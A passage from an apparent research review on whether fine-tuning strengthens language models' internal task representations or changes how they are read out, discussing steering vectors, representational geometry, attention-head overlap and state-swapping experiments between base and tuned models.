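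Davidson and colleagues used 50 datasets, mostly of simple tasks such as giving a country's currency or picking the animal from a list of words. For each dataset, a large Llama model wrote candidate instructions, and they kept the five that worked best. The original procedure also requires uninformative prompts, which Todd and colleagues made by shuffling the examples. Instructions have no examples to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced them with strings of random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia text, or instructions for other tasks. They matched each replacement to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned it. For example, "Create an opposing term" might become "Provide the plural version".

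The rest of the procedure was the same as Todd and colleagues'. The researchers built each vector from the top 20 heads and added it about a third of the way up the layers. The prompts contained a query such as "Q: Egypt A:" but no instruction or examples.

In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. The choice of layer exaggerated the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, whose base version responded better when the researchers added the vector at a higher layer. But the overall pattern was the same when they used the best layer for each model.

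Post-training also increased the average causal indirect effect of the top heads:

| Model | Instruction heads, base | Instruction heads, post-trained | Example heads, base | Example heads, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0036 | 0.0072 | 0.0139 | 0.0256 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0028 | 0.0067 | 0.0136 | 0.0147 |

The instruction heads are the top 20 heads for written instructions, and the example heads are the top 20 for prompts with examples. In the 8B model, the effect of the instruction heads more than doubled while that of the example heads barely changed, so the increase was largely specific to instructions. In the 3B model, the effects of both groups increased.

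In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but hardly changed after the final RL stage. Vectors from examples worked at every stage, including in the base model.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar advantage for instruction-tuned models across twelve tasks. Their accuracy with function vectors was higher than that of the base versions by an average of 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Llama gained 42 points at giving the first letter of a word but only 5 at translating into Spanish, where Mistral became slightly worse.

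### Adding a tuned model's vector to its base model

In the comparisons so far, each model processed its own vectors, so the higher scores could come from a better read-out rather than better vectors. Davidson and colleagues separated these explanations by adding instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models, which still had their original read-out.

In three base models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the vectors raised accuracy almost as high as the same vectors did in the post-trained models. In the two Llama-3.2 models, they had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Both are distilled models, meaning they learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, but Davidson and colleagues do not establish whether this explains the failure.

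In the three successes, the base models did better with the tuned model's state than with their own, as the strengthening hypothesis predicts. These results also count against the view that fine-tuning changes only the read-out, because the base model's read-out turned the tuned model's vectors into correct answers almost as well as the tuned model's read-out did.

However, a vector can steer a base model only if the later layers already respond to it. Fine-tuning therefore probably made instructions better at producing states that the base model could already use, rather than creating the task representations from nothing. *Patches of Nonlinearity* reports that pretrained models can also construct the same task-specific states, which supports the read-out hypothesis.

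With instructions in the prompt and no other help, the base models also performed fairly well, with Llama-3.1-8B averaging 77% and OLMo-2 82%. They must therefore have represented the task in some form, even though their instruction vectors worked poorly. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions engage the heads more diffusely than examples do, so 20 heads may capture too little of what a base model uses.

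A vector's size could also affect how well it steers a model. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding an example vector and an instruction vector together. If post-trained models produce larger vectors, size alone may explain some of those vectors' advantage in steering a base model.

The experiment also did not test held-out tasks. Davidson and colleagues used released models and did not control the models' post-training data. Requests to translate a word or name a capital are common, so the models had probably trained on some of these tasks. The experiment shows that post-training can improve the state for a task, but not that it does so for a task outside the training data.

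### A stronger code or a new route to it?

If fine-tuning strengthened a general code for tasks, an instruction and a set of examples for the same task should produce more similar states after training. Davidson and colleagues tested this in the attention heads that ranked in the top 20 for both kinds of prompt. The cosine similarity between these heads' outputs on instructions and on examples was no higher in post-trained models than in base models. The number of shared heads was also the same before and after post-training, with 7 in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

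In base models, the heads that ranked in the top 20 only for instructions lay on average several layers above the heads for examples, but in post-trained models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training left the mechanism for examples largely unchanged and appears to have added another way of inferring the task.

This is better evidence that fine-tuning builds new task representations than that it strengthens existing ones. It also limits what the strengthening hypothesis can explain. A new mechanism for instructions could help with an unfamiliar task when the prompt states it as an instruction, but we have less reason to expect it to help when the prompt gives only examples.

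### Abstract geometry from task sequences

A task representation can also become more useful by taking the same form for every input, so that what the model learns about the task from one input applies to the others. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether fine-tuning has this effect. They adapted an experiment that neuroscientists use to study inference in people.

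The model reads a long series of trials as text. Each line contains a made-up word such as "baf" or "teq", a response ("left" or "right") and a reward. There are four words and two hidden contexts, and the correct response to every word is reversed between the contexts. The context switches without warning every 15 to 32 trials. Each context is in effect a task, and the model has to infer from the rewards which one applies.

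The first answer after a switch is usually wrong. A model that has learned each word separately will then get the other words wrong too, whereas a model that represents the context can reverse all four answers after one mistake. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the next word it had not yet seen in the new context.

The experiments used eleven Llama and Qwen base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even before tuning, the models' internal structure was more regular in sessions that showed inference. In these sessions, a linear classifier trained to tell the contexts apart on two of the words was 85.0% accurate on the other two, compared with 75.4% in sessions without inference.

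Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned the models on complete sessions using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The loss covered only the responses and rewards, excluding the trial just after each switch. The test sessions used new made-up words and new sequences of trials.

To measure the geometry, they sorted hidden states into eight groups by context, response and size of reward, keeping only trials that the model got right. *Cross-condition generalisation performance* (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to separate the contexts on three groups from each and then classifies the remaining two groups. Chance is 0.5. The *parallelism score* (PS) measures whether a change of context shifts all the states in the same direction. Pair each of the four groups in one context with a group in the other, and let $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots,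 \mathbf{v}_4$ be the differences between the mean states of the pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{PS} = \max_{\text{pairings}} \; \frac{1}{6} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

A score of 1 means that the four differences all point the same way.

| Measure | Base models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that showed inference | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the first new word after the error | 45% | 77% |
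| Accuracy of a context classifier within the same groups | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| CCGP | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.481 | 0.638 |

The geometry changed most in the middle and upper layers. The training text never named the context, and the loss did not favour any particular geometry, so the more abstract structure came from learning to predict the responses and rewards.

These results fit the strengthening hypothesis well, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The models had trained on both mappings with different words, and the test used the same layout and the same two responses as the training. Fine-tuning made the representation of the context generalise to new inputs, but it is unknown whether it would help with a third mapping, such as one that reverses only two of the words. CCGP also rose modestly compared with the change in behaviour, so other changes may have contributed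 to that behaviour.

### Could clearer structure be a by-product?

Clearer task structure may result from better performance rather than cause it. A model that is about to answer correctly encodes different answers for antonym prompts and translation prompts, and this difference alone can separate the model's internal states for the two tasks.

Zeng and Wang addressed this by training the geometry directly in a separate run. They trained the models only to make the differences between contexts parallel, along with those between responses and between rewards. The loss did not include text prediction. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word rose from 45% to 63%. Training the upper third of the layers raised accuracy by 20.6 points and the middle third by 16.6, but the lower third by only 4.8, which was not statistically significant.

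This is good evidence that the geometry contributes to inference, but it isn't conclusive. The method groups the states using the true context and correct response for every trial, so the training still includes information about the right answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer states for "left" and "right".

Wu and Varshney produced task clusters in a small model before it could do any of the tasks, by training it to predict each task's identifying label from the instruction without showing it any input-output pairs. When the model later trained on the tasks themselves, it learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than one that had first trained on the instructions without labels. Here the task structure helped later learning, though the researchers had supplied the task labels and the model went on to train on those same tasks.

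The OLMo-2 results also make it unlikely that better vectors merely reflect better performance. Average accuracy with instructions in the prompt was 82.4% for the base model, 83.9% after SFT, 83.2% after DPO and 83.6% after RL, while the instruction vectors improved considerably. This is a mixed result for the strengthening hypothesis, because the better vectors brought almost no gain in accuracy, though the tasks may have been too easy to show one. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.1% as the vectors improved, so that comparison can't show which caused the other.

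Distinct task clusters in a model's hidden states don't guarantee correct answers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) plots a model's hidden states at the end of its answers and finds that they group mainly by task, and only secondarily by whether the answer is correct.

Uniform formats could also produce clear clusters. A model could separate the datasets in the FLAN collection just by recognising their templates. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the multi-task model and each single-task copy trained on the same templates and answer format, so their hidden states may have become similar partly because both had learned that format. Consistent with this, the pattern across layers was much less clear on unseen tasks, whose templates the multi-task model had not trained on.

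Davidson and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection. All their tasks used the same question-and-answer layout, so the layout could not indicate whether to give an antonym or a plural. They also left out several classification tasks whose instructions often failed to specify the answer format. But a vector could still raise accuracy by conveying that there is a task to do and that a short answer should follow. That might be enough for a model to guess "Cairo" after "Q: Egypt A:".

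Comparing different uninformative prompts helps test this possibility. Random tokens and Wikipedia fragments contain no sign of a task, so heads that stand out against them may only signal that a task is present. Instructions for other tasks also indicate a task, so heads that stand out against them are more likely to encode the specific task. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads did not differ greatly between the three kinds of prompt, which suggests that the vectors carry more than a general signal to answer.

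## The case that fine-tuning changes how existing representations are used

Under the read-out hypothesis, fine-tuning may only change how a model uses its existing internal state for a task. Base models can often do a task from a plain instruction, so they must already have some such state. Pretraining text is full of translations, summaries, quizzes and worked problems, and a model needs to distinguish between them to learn to predict such text. Fine-tuning could connect the state to a computation that didn't use it before, amplify a signal that was too weak to determine the answer, or change how much the state affects the answer relative to other influences (gating).

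A base model given the prompt "Give the opposite of hot." may represent the task as antonyms and still continue with another exercise, because exercises often come in lists. If fine-tuning on translation and summarisation teaches the later layers to carry out whatever task the hidden state represents, the model will answer "cold" without having been fine-tuned on antonyms. On this view, the variety of training tasks matters because it keeps the model from learning to do this for only one task.

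### Early studies of circuits

The view grew out of work on *circuits*, groups of attention heads and other model parts that carry out a computation together. Much of its early support came from two papers at the ICLR conference in 2024. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks, which follow explicit rules. *Patches of Nonlinearity* bases its claim that fine-tuning adds no new capabilities on their work. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, in which a model must track the things a text describes, such as which object is in which box. They found that fine-tuning enhanced the circuit the base model already used rather than replacing it.

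Xu Wang and colleagues found in a 2025 study of arithmetic that the important parts of the circuit stayed the same after fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed.

All of this evidence is consistent with both the read-out and strengthening hypotheses. A circuit includes the state that encodes what to do and the parts that act on that state, so an enhanced circuit could have a better state, a better read-out or both.

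### Instruction vectors

*Patches of Nonlinearity* looks for the task state at the end of the instruction, before the model has read the query. The experiments use OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in its base, SFT and DPO versions, on eight tasks. Four of the tasks form two pairs, and both tasks in a pair use the same queries. Given an adjective, the model must produce either its comparative or its antonym, and given an animal, it must either name a typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. The model can't tell from the query alone which of the two tasks to do. The other four tasks come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, and include counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

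The researchers ran the model on an instruction and a query, and stored the hidden states at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They then ran it on the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's hidden state at one layer with the stored state from that layer. If the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words, the stored state must have carried something about the instruction. It can't have carried the answer, because a transformer's tokens draw only on earlier tokens and the query comes later.

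The states did move the right answer up, most of all at particular layers. The paper calls them *instruction vectors*. Two layers patched together often did more than the two effects added up:

$$f(\mathbf{x}_i \cup \mathbf{x}_j) \ge f(\mathbf{x}_i) + f(\mathbf{x}_j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement and $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the state from layer $i$. In the post-trained 1B models, for instance, layers 3 and 7 were the best pair for the question about flying, though each gave a much smaller improvement alone. The paper calls such states *superadditive*.

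Part of this effect may come from how the paper measures improvement. Its main score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Suppose the answer starts at rank 50, either state alone lifts it to rank 10, and both together lift it to rank 1. The separate gains are 0.08 each and the joint gain is 0.98, even if the two states add equal amounts to the answer's raw score. The paper's significance test doesn't settle whether this explains the effect, because some of the ten best combinations it covers for each task are single layers, and these get p-values as extreme as those of real pairs. But in the 7B models, pairs of layers also beat single layers on the answer's raw score, which is less open to this objection.

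If the effect is real, it changes how to read the results in the previous section. Davidson and colleagues added each instruction vector at one layer, so their test would make a base model whose task state is spread over several layers look weaker than it is.

Superadditivity appeared in the base models as well as the tuned ones. The researchers also had another model write 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the hidden states. The probe was over 98% accurate for both base and tuned models. This agrees with the read-out hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than the patching result because the probe may have detected only vocabulary. Nearly all rewordings of an antonym instruction, for example, have to mention opposites.

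### Is tuning indispensable for using these states?

The paper goes further and claims that base models can form instruction vectors, but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for the vectors to select which circuit the later layers use. If this is correct, it would directly demonstrate the read-out hypothesis.

The evidence comes from tracing paths through the model without changing anything in it. The researchers expressed the model's computation on each prompt as a sum of paths from an input token to the output. To limit the number of paths, they let each head pass on information only from the token it attended to most, or from the top two. They kept the paths that placed the right answer among the model's 100 most likely words, and counted how often each head appeared on the paths from the end of the instruction. The same heads appeared for different tasks in the early layers, but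 the heads differed between tasks in the later layers. The paper interprets this later difference as the instruction vector selecting a circuit.

The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second specifies a "yes" or "no" answer. The token with the most paths was the full stop after the first sentence, where the task is already clear. This supports the idea that the model processes an instruction as soon as it is complete.

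But the experiments don't show that tuning is indispensable:

- Memory limits confined the tracing to the 1B models, which are the weakest at following instructions.
- The plot that illustrates the contrast between early and late layers appears to show the base model. If the contrast is a sign of circuit selection, the base model has it too.
- The overlap scores that accompany the plot compare the two settings of the tracing method (one attended token or two). They don't compare tasks. They are also high in the first layers and lower in the last ones for every version, falling from 0.91 to 0.24 in the base model on comparatives and from 0.84 to 0.48 after SFT.
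- The researchers did not swap one instruction vector for another and check whether the later heads changed with it.

The claim is also hard to accept in a strong form because OLMo-2's base model averaged 82% from instructions alone in Davidson and colleagues' experiment. It could hardly have scored so well if its task states had no influence on later computation. The results better fit the paper's milder suggestion that post-training refines these states without changing their nature. In the 7B models, patching improved answers more after post-training than before, while the 1B models showed no consistent difference.

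### The same heads after tuning

If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses its existing representations, the same attention heads should matter before and after fine-tuning. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewired or Gated?* using knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pretraining. For example, the model might be told that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asked to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Earlier work had found *context heads*, which promote the answer in the prompt, and *memory heads*, which promote the learned one.

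They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When a single sentence stated the false fact, the base models followed it far more often than the tuned ones:

| Model | Follows the false sentence, base | Follows it, tuned | Overlap of important heads | Overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
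| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

To measure the overlap of heads, Pandere and colleagues took the ten strongest context heads and the ten strongest memory heads in each version. For each type, they divided the number of heads that both versions shared by the number that appeared in either, then averaged the two results. If the versions share eight heads out of ten, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap between two random sets of ten would rarely exceed 0.05.

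They also suppressed the five strongest context heads. In the base models, this lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed the false sentence by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. In the tuned models, where that share was already lower, it fell by 10, 12 and 34 points. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. So the heads matter both before and after tuning, and tuning did not shift the choice to a new set of heads.

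Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates the circuit and does not rewire it. Their evidence against rewiring is good for attention heads, though Qwen's overlap of 0.60 is right at the threshold they had set for calling two sets the same. The evidence is weaker for connections, because the overlap falls to between 0.35 and 0.47 when they count the top 1,000 instead of the top 50.

The evidence for gating itself is weaker. If gating occurs, heads should rely more on memory after tuning. The researchers scored every head from −1 (pure memory) to +1 (pure context), and the average shifted by less than 0.05 in all three models. Two or three heads in each model switched between favouring memory and favouring context. These small changes may be enough to cause a drop of 40 to 50 points, but the study doesn't show that they do.

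The change in behaviour was also narrow. When a longer passage presented the same false fact with made-up supporting details, the tuned models followed it 88 to 99% of the time, nearly as often as the base models. Tuning therefore changed how the models treated a bare assertion, rather than reducing the prompt's influence in general. The same heads were important for both kinds of prompt.

### Swapping states between a base model and its tuned version

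A more direct method is to take a hidden state from one version of a model and put it into the other, as Prakash and colleagues had already done. The method works because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction in the hidden states usually keeps roughly the same meaning. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method to ask whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns that into an answer.

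His clearest case uses public data. The model must say whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. He measured how well the answers separate true from false statements with $d'$, a measure from psychology:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that the model leans more towards "True" on a random true statement than on a random false one, and $z$ converts this probability into standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 means the model does no better than chance, a negative value means it tends to rank false statements above true ones, and 4.54 is the highest value possible with 748 pairs of statements. A general preference for one answer doesn't affect $d'$, which matters here because two of the base models said "False" to nearly everything.

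| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Laubrock's probes, trained on the states at the end of the prompt, separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. Four of the base models did not use this information well in their answers, and post-training largely fixed this. Where the base model already answered correctly, no fix was needed. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the fix was present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

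Laubrock trained a further probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked the false ones above the true ones. The earlier failure seems to have occurred because the general signal for truth in these models tracked whether the city and the country matched, regardless of the negation.

To locate the repair, he proceeded as follows:

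1. Run one version of the model, the donor, on a prompt, and store its hidden states after layer $k$ at every token.
2. Run the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt up to layer $k$.
3. Replace the recipient's states at one part of the prompt with the donor's. The part may be the question, the statement, or the words after the statement, which ask for a one-word answer and end with "Answer:".
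4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and record how strongly it prefers "True" to "False".
5. Repeat for all statements and calculate $d'$. Then express the result as a share of the gap between the two versions:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

6. Repeat for other layers and other parts of the prompt, and with donor and recipient exchanged.

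If tuning changed only the read-out, putting the tuned model's states for the statement into the base model should not help, because the base model's own states for it are just as good. The gain should come from the states for the words after the statement, where the model forms its answer. Both predictions held from the middle of the network upwards. At layer 16 of 32, the SFT model's states for the words after the statement raised the base version of OLMo 2 from 0.63 to 3.26 and that of Apertus from −0.87 to 4.15 on a subset of 300 pairs, which fully repaired both base models.

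Lower down, the results for OLMo 2 don't fit. The table shows the share of the repair that the SFT model's states brought to its base model, on 100 pairs:

| Layer | States of the statement | States of the words after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Given the SFT model's layer-12 states for the statement, the base model did most of the task correctly, even though its later layers were unchanged. Replacing the statement's states at layer 20 or later made no difference, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens. The reverse replacement showed a similar pattern, lowering the SFT model's score from 3.09 to 1.38 at layer 12 but only to 2.92 at layer 16.

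In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated statement, and the base model's read-out could use the improved encoding. Laubrock then put the statement before the question, so the model processed it before seeing the task, and found nearly the same pattern, with a peak of 75% at layer 12. The change is therefore in how the model encodes negation itself and does not depend on the question.

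Apertus comes closer to a pure change of read-out. Its SFT states for the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair, while its states for the words after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. The two Gemma models fall in between, with the statement's states transferring at most 19% and 45%. In the larger Gemma model, states for the question before the statement transferred 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48, while those for the words after the statement transferred only 9%. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions assigned only 19% and 26% of their probability to the two permitted answers.

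### A case where tuning made answers worse

Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the six model families. A change in how the models use the information can explain this more easily than a gain in knowledge can, since the information was still present in the models.

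On summaries of textbook chapters, SFT lowered OLMo 2's score from −0.12 to −0.50 and Apertus's from 0.43 to −0.04. In OLMo 2, swapping the states of the text between the base and SFT models made no difference at any of the twelve layers tested, and the states of the words after the text carried the change from layer 12 on. This result fits a pure read-out account better than any other in the study. Apertus is the exception, because the states of the text carried part of its change up to layer 12, between 22 and 46% when they were moved from the SFT model into the base model. They carried none from layer 14 on.

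Fine-tuning for negation changed how OLMo 2 encoded the input but mostly did not change how Apertus did, while the reverse was true for authorship. Whether fine-tuning alters the encoding or the read-out seems to depend on the combination of model and task, so generalising from a few cases is risky.

Changes in a model's lower layers can also change its read-out. Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model combined with the SFT model's upper layers scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model. The first 8 SFT layers combined with the base model's upper layers scored −0.50. The weights responsible for the change were therefore in the lower layers, even though its effect appeared at the words after the text. Some hybrids, including these two, scored outside the range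 between the two original models, so the exact figures deserve caution.

### What two thousand examples can change

These comparisons use finished models, whose training differed in many ways, so Laubrock ran a controlled experiment. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included about 2,000 news texts, each paired with the question of whether a person or an AI had written it. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another.

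| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same kind of news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The values are $d'$. Correct labels helped a great deal, including on textbook summaries, a genre absent from the added data. Random labels taught the model to reply with the permitted words but brought almost no gain on those summaries, so learning the answer format can't explain the improvement.

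Meanwhile, the representation of the texts hardly changed. A probe trained on the base model's states for the texts worked almost as well on the tuned model's states. For news and textbook summaries, however, the probes' scores were so close to the maximum that a small change could have gone undetected.

The chat messages are the most informative case because fine-tuning on the correct labels made the model worse than chance on them. Laubrock's explanation was that features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. A probe that he trained on news in the base model did rank the chats backwards, with a $d'$ of −0.44. If fine-tuning had connected the answer to this existing signal, the tuned model should make the same mistakes as the probe on individual messages. The correlation between the probe's scores and the tuned model's answers was 0.68, compared with 0.04 for the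 model tuned on random labels.

Classifiers that used only word and letter patterns from the same news texts matched the tuned model's answers less closely, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. So the model had learned more than a list of telltale words. It appears to have started using a signal that pretraining had already produced, and this signal determined where the training generalised well and where it went wrong. No other experiment in this section ties generalisation so closely to a representation in the base model.

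The study covers only one question in one model. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone also did not reproduce the decline that the official SFT caused in OLMo 2. The experiment therefore shows how fine-tuning can change a read-out, but not that the released model changed for the same reason.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

The read-out hypothesis is part of a wider dispute over whether post-training elicits capabilities that a base model already has or creates new ones. A well-known version of the first view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training mostly teaches style and format. The dispute is hard to settle without a rule for when a base model "has" a capability. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a literal sense it can already produce any text.

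Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical rule based on a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and further optimisation. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The training method does not determine which of these happens. SFT can create a capability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and RL can merely amplify what the base model already does.

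They derive the idea from a formula that resembles free energy in physics. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be a reward. RL often maximises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to $p_0$. The best solution is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

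where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training multiplies what is already there, so a behaviour with almost no probability at the start needs an enormous reward to become common. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\log \frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

In an invented example, the base model gives a correct solution (reward 1) with probability 0.001 and a common mistake (reward 0) with probability 0.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model is still about three times as likely to make the mistake as to give the correct solution. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct solution is 44 times as likely as the mistake. On a test with one attempt per question, this would look like a sudden new ability, although the base model had about a 63% chance of finding the solution at least once in 1,000 attempts.

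Li and Liu treat SFT in the same way. They define an "energy" for each answer by how much more probable it is in the training examples than in the base model:

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

As $p_0$ approaches zero for an answer that the examples contain, the energy has no lower limit, and describing training as a reweighting of existing behaviour no longer makes sense. On this account, that is the border between elicitation and creation. Behaviours that the model could reach only through a chain of unlikely steps fall between the two.

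Researchers can apply the rule by sampling a base model many times before they credit training with a new ability. But the result depends on how many samples they take. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is accessible only to a laboratory with enough computers. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to estimate it.

Li and Liu's rule also can't distinguish between the three hypotheses, because it concerns only what a model outputs. Suppose a base model names the right capital in one attempt out of fifty and its tuned version does so every time. This is elicitation under the rule, but tuning could have caused it by making the state for the task clearer, by improving the read-out of the same state, or by teaching the model to answer with a single name. Evidence for elicitation therefore isn't evidence for the read-out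 hypothesis in particular.

### Tuned models and base models with examples

Showing a base model examples is another way to find out what it can do. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared instruction-tuned models without examples to their base models with examples, across many tasks. They trained 90 models, starting from two sizes of Llama 2 and from Mistral 7B, on 37 datasets from the FLAN collection. The tests included datasets used in training, others not used in training, and one from a cluster they had left out entirely.

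Tuned models tended to do well where their base models did well from examples, and the correlation between their scores was significant. Without examples, the base models scored close to chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do, though the choice of tuning tasks also affected the results.

They also tried to separate understanding an instruction from solving the task. They tuned a model to write its own examples of the task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. If the base model can solve the task using the examples, the tuned model must have identified the task well enough to illustrate it, and the base model must already be able to do the rest. This is close to the division between a task state and its read-out, with text in place of a hidden state.

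The read-out hypothesis predicts a correlation of this kind, but so do other explanations. Some tasks are harder than others, which alone would make any two models' scores correlate across tasks. Tuning could also build better task states that raise every score without changing how the tasks rank. The format hypothesis can explain the correlation too, since examples also convey the answer format.

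### Do these results reach held-out tasks?

A defender of the strengthening hypothesis can reply that little of this evidence concerns held-out tasks. In a knowledge conflict, the task is always to choose between two sources for a fact, so the important heads could stay the same even if fine-tuning transformed how the model represents tasks. Judging whether an AI wrote a textbook summary is also a single task, and tuned models get worse at it.

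Judging negated statements was probably not a held-out task either. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and he estimated about 2,300 for Apertus. He found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. These results fit his view that tuning improves a read-out when the data contain valid examples of the judgement, but they also mean that his best example of a repair may be ordinary learning from similar tasks.

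A sharper test of the read-out hypothesis would put the base model's state for a held-out task into the tuned model. One of Laubrock's swaps comes close. When the question came before the statement, swapping the instruction and question states between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 or Apertus had no effect at layer 8 or 16. The base model's encoding of the question was apparently good enough for the tuned model. But later tokens may already have received the necessary information from the tuned model's own encoding of the question at lower layers, and in the larger Gemma model the question's states mattered a great deal.

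One can also question what Laubrock counts as read-out. He asks whether the model represents a property of the text, such as its truth, and assigns everything after the text to the read-out. But that includes the words that pose the question and call for the answer, where Todd, Hendel and their colleagues looked for task representations. Putting the SFT model's states from those words into the base model made it do the task, and putting the base model's states into the SFT model ruined its answers, taking Apertus from 4.15 to −1.09 at layer 16. If those states partly encode which judgement to make, then fine-tuning changed a task representation. Laubrock speculates that a tuned model may interpret the task differently, much as the instructions in a psychology experiment determine which features people attend to.

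His experiment can't distinguish a new task state from a finished answer, because the donor and the recipient always read the same statement. In Apertus, the last token's state was enough to repair the base model, and by layer 16 that token may already contain the verdict. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their task vector from a prompt with a different query. Doing the same here would show whether the tuned model's states help the base model judge a new statement or only pass on the answer to the old one.

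The circuit selection that *Patches of Nonlinearity* proposes raises the same difficulty. If a base model's state for antonyms has no effect until tuning connects it to the heads that find antonyms, one could say either that tuning put an old representation to new use or that it built the representation by connecting it. The second description fits equally well because a task representation, in the sense used here, has to change the model's behaviour, which the state did not do before tuning. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the base model's state already has an effect. It did when Davidson and colleagues steered base models with tuned models' vectors, and their three successes count against the view that tuning changes only the read-out.

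## The case that fine-tuning teaches answer format and general habits

A base model can work out the right answer and still get no credit. Asked for the opposite of "hot", it may put "cold" in the middle of a paragraph, and a grader that expects only that word will mark the reply wrong. Under the format hypothesis, much of the gain on held-out tasks comes from correcting such failures. The model learns to answer briefly, in a permitted form, and then stop. Better working habits may also help on longer tasks.

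The view that fine-tuning teaches format and general habits is close to the read-out hypothesis, because both assume that the base model already has most of the ability it needs. They differ over whether the change depends on the task. A better read-out would give the model's state for a particular task, such as finding antonyms, more control over the answer. Learning a format would change the model in much the same way for every task, and no task state would have to become clearer or more influential.

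### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

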